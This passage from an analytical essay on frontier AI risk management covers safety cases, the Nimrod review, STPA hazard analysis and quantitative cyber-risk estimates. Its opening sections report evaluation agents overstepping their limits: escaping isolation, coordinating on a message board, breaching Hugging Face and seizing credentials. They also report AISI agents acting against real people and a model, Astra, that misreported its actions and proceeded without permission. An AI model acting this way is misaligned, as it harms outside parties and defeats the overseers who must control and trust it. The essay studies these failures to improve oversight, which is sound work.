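The first five requirements generalise from the incident, but the first, an automatic pause for unanswered alerts, doesn't fit it very well. Staff did respond to the June alert, so the pause would have changed nothing. The August rule deals with their mistake better, because it makes responders justify letting a run continue. Only the last requirement, on dissent and vetoes, clearly comes from a wider practice of having outsiders challenge a project.

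The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, inside or outside the company. The July agents were in an evaluation, which is neither reinforcement learning nor deployment. Better isolation and monitoring would protect evaluations that share infrastructure with training, but a team could complete a safety case for training and still run a dangerous evaluation.

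### Stage-by-stage review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers testing more directly. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and places testing in the first stage. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet know how the model tends to behave. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and on controls in the surrounding software.

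This is closer to a wider analysis of hazards. At each stage, OpenAI considers what the model can reach and what would limit the damage if one protection failed, much as the nuclear rules require defence in depth. But the specific measures, such as the ban on internet access during training, still come from the July incident.

A review before each advance would not have applied to the July prototype, however, because OpenAI never intended it to leave the research stage. OpenAI has to assess the protections for such a model within that stage. It writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how many the group reviews.

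### Government guidance in October

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond the limits of their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing: tighter limits on access, monitoring during evaluations, and a reassessment of how it designs tests. OpenAI's isolation had failed, whereas AISI had allowed its agents online, but both organisations concluded that they needed to monitor evaluations as they happened. That makes it more likely that the need for live monitoring extends beyond one company's faulty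 software.

On 12 October AISI published its view of the practices that frontier developers most urgently need. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, presents it as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It draws on three years of testing and research with several partners, which is a much broader basis than one incident. But all of that experience comes from existing models, and a list ordered by urgency could easily leave out a hazard that no model has yet shown. AISI hopes that developers will help turn the practices into technical standards, and does not want to impose requirements.

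Four days later, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set. Their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical machinery, neither of which happened in July, so the agencies start from a general kind of failure. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to begin a run only after a structured risk assessment has satisfied the leadership. An operator who followed this advice could protect the people a capability test might harm before running the test.

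### The argument for learning from running systems

OpenAI has long argued that developers need to release systems to make them safe. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a model. On its safety page, *Safety at every step*, the company writes, "We use real-world feedback to help make our AI safer and more helpful."

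On this view, waiting only postpones the discovery of unforeseen hazards until the models are more powerful and the damage is worse, so a developer does better to release early models while the stakes are limited, find out how they fail, and correct the faults before building the next ones.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, similarly argues that companies should publish rough commitments and improve them with use, as they do with products. He says research mature enough to support rigorous risk management could take decades, and premature regulation might be badly designed. He calls his approach perhaps "the best hope of developing workable risk reduction practices fast enough". He suggests that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour than about how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions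 it has listed.

His argument is easier to accept than the one about systems, because a company can correct a vague rule with little trouble if nothing has gone wrong in the meantime. But the July incident that exposed the weakness of OpenAI's rule also harmed another company.

The incident supports part of OpenAI's argument. Someone listing hazards in 2025 might well have missed hundreds of agents with separate tasks pooling their work on an improvised message board. But the main elements were familiar. AI researchers had known for a decade that systems find unintended ways to earn rewards. OpenAI's own framework already covered much of the hazard in its research categories "Undermining Safeguards" and "Long-range Autonomy", but the company had not yet attached safeguards to them.

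### Small, visible and reported failures

People can learn safely from failures only if the small ones come first and somebody notices them. If agents cause ten small incidents for every disaster, the chance that a disaster comes first is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If staff notice only one in ten of the small incidents, they can expect one warning per disaster, and the chance that a disaster comes before any warning rises to 50%.

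OpenAI was fortunate that the incident was fairly small. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. But the agents also gained access to production credentials at Hugging Face, and the damage was limited partly because they were only looking for help with a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more harm.

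The failure was also easier to see than future ones may be, because the agents wrote out their reasoning and posted messages in ordinary language. Even so, 68 days passed between the first note and the alert of 19 July, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will be less useful if later models stop writing down their intentions.

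Outsiders know this much because OpenAI chose to publish a detailed account. It also invited METR and Redwood to investigate, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so the public depends largely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

The US practices could help here because they also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Recording near-misses would give developers many more small failures to learn from. The first message board, in May, should have counted as a near-miss by the time agents used it to share ways of getting online.

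### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can fail if the people writing it treat a system's decades of use as proof that it is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The British government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

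He concluded that escaping fuel had most likely caught fire on a very hot air duct. Three changes had created the danger: the original duct in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in 1989. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, successive modifications had produced a hazard that nobody properly assessed as a whole.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, a ministry project team managed it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and the case did not properly address the risk of the fire that destroyed the aircraft. He judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

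He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. They also missed warnings, including a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

Thirty years of flying without a particular kind of fire is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 30 aircraft each fly 500 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 450,000 hours. By the rule of three, having no such fire in that time shows with 95% confidence only that the fire happens less than once in 150,000 hours. Hours flown before a modification provide little evidence about a hazard that the modification created.

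Haddon-Cave recommended four principles: leadership, independence, attention to people, and simplicity. He wanted an airworthiness authority independent of the people who operate and pay for the aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to discourage the people writing them from assuming that the aircraft was safe. Risk cases would be shorter, and the people who knew the aircraft would write them instead of leaving the thinking to contractors. Staff at every level would have to feel able to report problems and question decisions.

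### Which of the remedies OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's September guidelines contain several of these. The training team writes its own case, and the leader in charge of a run answers for it in performance reviews. The dissent report is probably the best protection against the "safe anyway" assumption, because its author's job is to find reasons the run is unsafe. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the evidence and let employees request the original records of a serious incident.

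The rules are weaker on independent review. Whoever writes the dissent report works for OpenAI, as do the leaders with vetoes, and at least one of those leaders may also be responsible for delivering the research. If three leaders each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time. If all three relied on a safety case that left the flaw out, the second and third reviewers would add very little. QinetiQ was a separate company and still failed to challenge the Nimrod safety case properly, so an outside auditor would not be enough without time, access and a willingness to disagree.

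The guidelines contain no equivalent of the Military Aviation Authority. No body outside OpenAI can veto a training run under them, and OpenAI can rewrite them at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027. That body would need some protection from the three companies to fill the role Haddon-Cave had in mind. Mowshowitz is unsure that OpenAI's guidelines are sufficient but thinks they would be far better than current practice if fully implemented.

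Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that begin only once a model exists. OpenAI's would begin earlier, before a run of reinforcement learning but after pretraining has produced a capable model. Some would concern runs already under way, on which the company has spent a great deal of money. A reviewer of such a run faces some of the same pressure as the people who assessed an aircraft already in service.

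OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes halt its own work even when doing so sets it back. It kept its largest planned training run on hold in August and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In internal tests, Astra had been less honest about its actions than its predecessor and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. Before July, OpenAI's leaders already had the power to cancel a release.

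## Deriving requirements by hazard analysis

Most of the rules OpenAI wrote in September 2026 dealt with weaknesses that its agents had already exploited. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and railways also look for weaknesses before they harm anyone. One of their main methods is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. The engineering standards body SAE has since published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which defines the terms, the steps and the documents an analysis should produce.

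A fault tree traces a hazard back to parts that fail, whereas STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended. For example, if all the alarms on a hospital ward work and its one nurse answers them in the order they sound, the patient in most danger may still be the last to get help on a busy night. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

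### The steps of an analysis

Leveson and Thomas group the work into four stages, but it is easier to follow as six steps:

1. Name the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable, such as a death or a breach of privacy.
2. Name the hazards, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Each hazard, turned round, gives a first constraint. "Aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
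3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, what commands they can give and what feedback they get. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation.
4. Take each command in turn and ask when it would cause a hazard by being missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or too short.
5. Trace the causes. A controller may lack feedback, follow a bad rule, or have a mistaken picture of what it controls.
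6. Write a requirement that removes each cause or limits the damage.

The list grows quickly. A small diagram with five commands gives 20 questions at the fourth step. If half of them reveal a problem, and each problem has two to five causes, the analyst has 20 to 50 causes to deal with.

### A trail-finding assistant

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) works through these steps for an assistant that recommends walking trails, based on one that runs inside ChatGPT. When a user asks for, say, dog-friendly trails in a particular district, the language model looks them up in a trail database and writes an answer. As far as the researchers knew, only the developers' instructions and ChatGPT's own safeguards would catch the model's mistakes.

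The researchers listed 20 groups with an interest in the assistant, including hikers, local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They asked what each group valued and what losing that would mean, and identified 145 losses. For example, hikers value accurate information, so inaccurate information is a loss. The researchers derived 1,159 hazards from these losses and merged them into 50. One was that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Another was that staff have no central place to monitor the assistant's performance and users' feedback.

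The researchers examined the second of these in more detail. It fits STPA's definition of a hazard poorly because it is a missing safeguard, but an assistant that nobody monitors could give hikers wrong information for weeks. The researchers added a dashboard to the control structure, and alerts for the person operating the assistant. Data scientists could then upgrade or downgrade the language model, or change its instructions.

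Next they asked how that command could go wrong. The data scientists could destabilise the service by upgrading too early, without thorough checks, or leave users with poor answers by upgrading too late. They might make these mistakes because they trusted a new version that was better in general, without checking how it worked with the trail database, or because they had too much data to read and no clear priorities.

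The analysis exposed a flaw in the first design as well, since a dashboard is useless unless someone looks at it, and an operator who gets too many false alarms may stop looking. Hong and colleagues therefore ended with three requirements:

- The system sends automated alerts.
- Engineers track false alarms and eliminate their causes.
- A named person checks in with the operator every month.

They do not give a test for these requirements, but a drill would provide one. The developers could run a copy of the service with a model version that misreads which trails are closed, then check whether the alert goes off, the operator reacts and the data scientists restore the old version. Repeating the drill after a week of false alarms would test whether the operator still pays attention. To test the monthly check-ins, an inspector could read a year of records and ask the operator what had changed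 as a result.

The drill also needs a time limit, which STPA cannot supply because the limit depends on how much harm is tolerable. In a model evaluation, evaluators could test the other hazard by asking for trails on a day with a flood warning, but they couldn't find out whether anyone reads the alerts.

### Requirements on people, procedures and screens

Medical software gives more examples of hazards outside the model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI and tried it on three systems. One was an algorithm at a Dutch hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening illness caused by infection, in premature babies. It is meant to prompt clinicians to start tests before they would otherwise suspect the illness. The hospital was running it only for research, not for diagnosis.

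One hazard was that a clinician misdiagnoses the baby. Even if an audit of the algorithm alone showed acceptable accuracy, a clinician might misread an alarm or trust it too much. The risk also depends on hospital policy. If the hospital requires physicians to follow the alarm, the algorithm in effect controls the physician, although its test scores stay the same.

Another hazard came from the training data, which might include information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a particular blood test when they suspect sepsis, an algorithm could learn that babies who have had the test often have sepsis. It would score well on past records, which contain the same clue, but it would be of little use for warning doctors before they suspect anything.

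Rismani and colleagues also analysed COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who misunderstands what information the program needs might enter the wrong details, and the program would return a score without indicating the quality of the data.

How people rely on a system can matter as much as its accuracy. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a May 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla steering itself with Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car's automated control system could not identify the crossing lorry, and that the system's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. A test of the vision system could have revealed only the first problem.

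The table takes each of these hazards one step further, to the place where a requirement would fall.

| What goes wrong | Where the requirement falls | Why a test of the model could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician misreads a sepsis alarm | Staff training, and how the screen explains the alarm | The alarm itself may be accurate |
| Training data reflect doctors' existing suspicions | The procedure for choosing data | The test data contain the same clues |
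| A judge enters the wrong details into COMPAS | The input form, which should check them and warn the judge | Testers enter the right details |
| A driver stops watching the road | The way the car keeps its driver engaged | A vision test involves no driver |

Organisations can have gaps of the same kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on public documents to model a typical frontier AI company that uses coding agents internally, and applies STPA and two related methods to it. The documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but often did not name who was responsible for a decision. For instance, they identified someone who could widen a model's deployment, but nobody with a matching power to narrow it. A real company may have such a person and not say so, but OpenAI's handling of the June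 alert is a reason to ask whether it does.

### What the studies of STPA measured

The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than ordinary discussion consists mostly of examples. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, the lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The people who supplied information varied by system:

| System | People consulted |
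|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Two experts who had helped to build it |
| Automated insulin dosing for diabetes | Two researchers, in monthly meetings over eight months |
| Image generators that artists use to plan videos | Eight people in interviews and 15 in a workshop |

The study produced nine control diagrams, three for each system. The analysis identified five hazards and a preliminary list of nine unsafe control actions for the collection and processing of the sepsis data alone. Rismani and colleagues also compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail. They found STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that arise from how a company develops a product. They tried their guidelines on graduate students and revised the guidelines in response, but did not have a second group analyse the same systems by unstructured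 discussion. They also do not report the total hours of work.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) similarly concludes that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A fair experiment would give the same system to several teams, randomly assign half of them to use STPA, and have independent reviewers judge which hazards were real and serious. Both groups would need equal time, since anyone who looks for longer will probably find more.

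Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged that fixing the defects they found at an earlier stage would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. If each engineer spent half their time on it, the analysis took five months of one person's work, which is a small effort for preventing four major incidents. However, the estimate is Google's own, and it is easier to see that a defect would cause an incident once the incident has happened. The pilot also dealt with keeping online services running, which engineers understand better than the behaviour of frontier models.

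Language models can make part of the work much faster. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest hazards for all 145 losses, which took a few minutes and cost less than $2. People still had to supervise the merging and judge which hazards mattered, and somebody still has to turn hazards into requirements. The researchers designed safeguards for three of the 50 merged hazards. Those three did not include the hazard about trails in dangerous conditions, which they say they would not have anticipated without the analysis. Their position paper includes no trial with developers, so it can't establish how much time a typical team would save.

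### From the whole system to one component

Some requirements fall on the model, and engineers then have to translate a rule for the whole system into one that developers can test on a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) provide a procedure for this in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS).

AMLAS begins after engineers have analysed the system's hazards and decided what the machine-learning component must contribute to safety. Developers turn that contribution into requirements for performance and robustness. Performance requirements cover matters such as how often the component must be right, and robustness requirements set the conditions in which it must stay right. Both guide the choice of training data and the tests the finished model must pass.

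*Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2023) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for a simulated car. The system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Radar detects an object in the car's path, and a machine-learning component uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. One requirement is that this component identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.

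The hazard explains why the component must recognise pedestrians from far enough away for the car to stop. But Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and kept it because their experiments showed that their system could reach it. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions, so this requirement combines a hazard from the forward chain with a pass mark that depends partly on what a prototype could do.

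Connecting the figure to harm would take more information. Suppose the component misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and the car fails to brake only if the component misses the same person five times in a row. If each miss is independent, the car fails to brake about twice in a million encounters. If the misses have a lasting cause, such as dark clothing at night, it could fail to brake in as many as 7 encounters in 100. The same accuracy could therefore be more than adequate or far too low.

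### How far the requirements depend on a design

STPA needs a description of a system, so its requirements always depend partly on a design that someone has already chosen. The hazards identified at the start depend on the design least. For example, "The assistant recommends a trail in hazardous conditions" is a hazard whether the advice comes from a language model or a park ranger. A later requirement, such as a monthly check-in with the operator, makes sense only for a service with an operator. The NRC's Part 53 makes a similar division, with one dose limit for every reactor and equipment chosen separately for each design.

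A requirement can depend on a design without depending on how well existing products perform. The rule about check-ins, for example, would stay the same even if no other trail assistant were monitored, whereas AILuminate's Good grade becomes easier to earn if the reference models get worse.

Choosing the system's boundary is a more serious difficulty. Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to include the parts of a system that its designers have some control over, taking into account how much they know about each part. Dobbe gives a good reason for this: designers can then turn hazards into requirements they can carry out. But a company could use the same advice to leave out harms that arise when other people use its product.

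Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Developers might adjust it until its predictions satisfy a measure of fairness. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next version. Analysing the software alone would miss this problem, so Dobbe recommends also analysing the sources of the data and the police who use the predictions. The developer cannot change police practice alone, so some of the resulting requirements would have to fall on the police force or its regulator.

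### Models with no fixed use

A sepsis alarm has a single purpose, but customers can use a frontier model for almost anything, so an analyst cannot draw a control structure for every possible use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier systems and deal with narrow ones.

Rismani and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with image generators. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for deciding whether anyone could control a hazard, so they analysed how an artist produces and shares a storyboard, a set of pictures for planning a video. The artist chooses the prompts, filters screen the images, and somebody decides whether to publish them. A requirement at any of these steps could prevent the spread of false or harmful pictures.

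Carlucci and colleagues analysed the company instead of the model's many uses. A company has a finite number of teams, permissions and approval procedures, whatever its agents are working on. This approach works well for internal deployment, where the developer controls most of the surroundings.

In both cases the requirements apply to a particular deployment, so meeting them does not certify the model itself as safe. A developer can analyse its own company and products, and a hospital that buys a model can analyse its wards. Neither analysis will cover a use that a customer invents later, and if the model's parameters can be downloaded, the developer may be unable to impose any safeguard. Capability evaluations remain useful in those cases because they can reveal what a model could do in settings nobody has analysed. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using them alongside hazard analysis.

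Rismani and colleagues added a cause of harm that traditional STPA does not usually consider, which is that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace the safeguards. They advise revising the analysis when the system changes. A company that updates its model every few weeks would have to do this often, or at least check which parts still hold.

### Incomplete lists of hazards

MIRI objects that any list of threat scenarios from AI companies may be fatally incomplete, and this objection also applies to STPA. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot ensure that an analysis is exhaustive. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and they call their own results exploratory.

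The method makes some omissions visible. An analyst who has drawn five commands must answer 20 questions about them, and a reviewer can see any left blank. But the analyst can only ask about what is on the diagram. In July 2026, OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, so a diagram based on its intentions would have left out the connection between agents that the incident later revealed.

Defining a hazard as a state of the system gives some protection against such gaps. The list could have included "Agents act on computers outside the test" even if nobody had imagined the message board. A requirement to detect this state and stop the run works however the agents get out, as long as the monitor can detect them. Dobbe similarly argues that designers should expect models to fail and focus on whether the fail-safe measures work.

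Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, and comparing their lists. The overlap between lists can be used to estimate how many hazards were missed, much as biologists estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists, so together they have found 46. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, so about four have not been found.

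Both assumptions are doubtful. Some hazards are harder to imagine than others, and teams with similar training tend to miss the same ones. The estimate is then too low, and it leaves out any hazard that neither team could have thought of.

Language models could make this worse if both teams use the same one. Suppose each team finds 40 hazards and 38 of them match. The estimated total is about 42, and the teams have already found 42 between them, so the list would look complete even if the model had led both teams to miss the same hazard.

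Software used for hazard analysis can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description steering the analysis and the tool emailing its report while errors remain unresolved. Each hazard leads to a constraint on the tool, such as holding back the report until someone has dealt with the errors.

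## Setting test thresholds from tolerable harm

Hazard analysis can show that a service needs an alarm, but not how often the alarm may fail. Someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable and work out what a test must therefore require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI, proposes doing this for AI models in two stages. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, such as a limit on how far a model may raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. Analysts then estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed it, and the company uses that estimate to help set its capability threshold.

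AI companies already write threat scenarios, but the GovAI researchers object that companies mostly consider whether a model could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so. A capability threshold set that way can be too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or their targets may have better defences. Thresholds for different dangers can also be inconsistent. A company might restrict models at a level of hacking skill that would cause one death a year, yet accept a level of biological knowledge that would cause a hundred. If it estimated both in deaths, it would see the discrepancy.

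Setting the limit in advance also helps guard against biased judgment, because a company with an expensive model ready for sale has a strong incentive to judge the model's risk acceptable, whatever it is.

### Why risk estimates should not decide alone

For now, the GovAI researchers want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several. Their main reason is that the estimates are unreliable, because there have been few AI disasters to learn from and nobody understands well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and vulnerable targets.

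A strict rule would also give companies a reason to estimate risk low, and when evidence is thin, they can pick the assumptions that give the answer they want. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests having outside assessors each judge a single step. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much AI helps with forming the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. None of them would know whether their figure pushed the total over the limit. This helps less if they all share an employer. If each of five assessors understates a probability by a fifth, the product falls to about a third of its proper value.

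An estimate can influence a decision without settling it. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to run more thorough tests or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. The researchers would also let a company keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability has substantial benefits or there are good reasons to doubt the estimates. That is sensible while estimates are poor. But a company can nearly always find a reason to doubt an estimate that would delay a product, so it should at least have to publish the reason.

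### From a scenario to a probability

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to make such estimates. They developed the method at SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' frameworks. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a small set that is realistic, historically common or especially open to help from AI.
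2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate every factor for a baseline world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Analysts use incident reports and past rates, and an expert reviews the figures.
4. Choose a benchmark relevant to each factor and rank its tasks by difficulty.
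5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total yearly harm.

The total comes from multiplying the factors:

Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker may have to get into a network, run a program there, gain an administrator's rights and copy the files, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step. Suppose an attack has five such steps, each with a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, a test of a single skill would show only a modest improvement, but the whole attack would succeed 16.8% of the time, more than twice as often.

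Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to match with a benchmark, but a detailed model leaves out every route that its makers did not think of. An expert who estimates the chance of breaking in by any means can allow for unusual routes without listing them.

The fifth step links test scores to probabilities. Experts imagine a model that can solve a certain task more than nine times in ten, along with everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They might then estimate the chance that a criminal gang using this model could write a particular kind of malicious software. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values in between.

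For every estimate, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts first work alone, then discuss their answers and revise them separately, without having to agree. A computer then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results show the average total and how uncertain the total is.

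### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, measuring harm in dollars. It compares the baseline with the AI of October 2025. The best published results it uses are 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5% for an OpenAI coding agent on BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities.

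| Attack | Attacker | Estimated harm with the AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a hijacked email account to divert an invoice payment | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Stealing data with bought passwords, then demanding money | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
| Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
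| Flooding a bank or online business with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | About ten people with about $1 million | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten people with about $1 million | Lower |
| Sabotaging a regional electricity network | A leading state-level organisation | Higher |
| Sabotaging a network that serves several US states | A leading state-level organisation | Higher |
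| Spying on a weapons manufacturer | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Lower |

Estimated harm rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. The estimates were even higher for a future AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. Depending on the scenario, harm rose mainly because AI brought in more attackers, helped more attacks succeed or made each successful attack more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

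The two decreases probably result in part from how Murray and colleagues made the estimates. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and each had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

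The simulated experts thought that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For quantities, the researchers calculated the average by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess, and the highest value, then dividing the total by six. With a best guess of 3, a baseline range of 1 to 20 has an average of 5.5, while a range of 2 to 4 has an average of 3. The estimated harm would therefore fall by 45% with no change in the best guess.

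The researchers could compare human and simulated experts only on the one scenario that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 55% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

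Both groups made mistakes. One human expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of it. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks. This is a serious problem for setting a threshold, because if estimated harm falls and then rises again as scores improve, it can cross the limit at several scores. Using Claude also raises a question of independence, because it was both a source of the estimates and one of the products they covered.

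The researchers needed another approximation to convert a real model's results to the experts' scale. The OpenAI agent had solved five BountyBench tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, the closest such total below 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve those 14 tasks and nothing harder. The agent had actually failed to solve 12 of the 14 and had solved three much harder tasks.

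Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In their scenarios, they assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on a model, and they do not account for defenders using AI to improve their own methods. The nine scenarios together also do not cover all cybercrime. The results are more useful for deciding what to investigate next, such as why the estimates for quantities vary so much more than those for probabilities.

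### The falsified estimates

The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong baseline figures. They altered three of 12 probabilities for a ransomware attack, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all 12 to one cybersecurity expert.

| Step in the attack | Original best guess | Altered figure | The expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious programs on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
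| Gaining an administrator's rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the attacker |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The expert objected to all three figures, and his alternative for the first was closer to the original. But the researchers had warned him that some values might be false, so he had more reason to look for errors than an ordinary reviewer would. He also called a figure that had been raised from 70% to 90% only "a little high", which could mean that he believed 85%.

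The published log covers only the three altered figures. If he also objected to most of the other nine, his objections are little evidence that he can spot a false one. A better test would use several experts, give them no warning and count their objections to genuine figures. Even then, it would show only that the reviewers agree with the people who built the model, and both could be wrong.

### A threshold worked out from a tolerance

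In a hypothetical country, criminals attack small firms 1,000 times a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly harm is $20 million. The government decides to tolerate another $10 million of harm from a new AI model. If the number of attacks and the cost of each success stay the same, the total of $30 million permits 30 successes, or a success rate of 3%.

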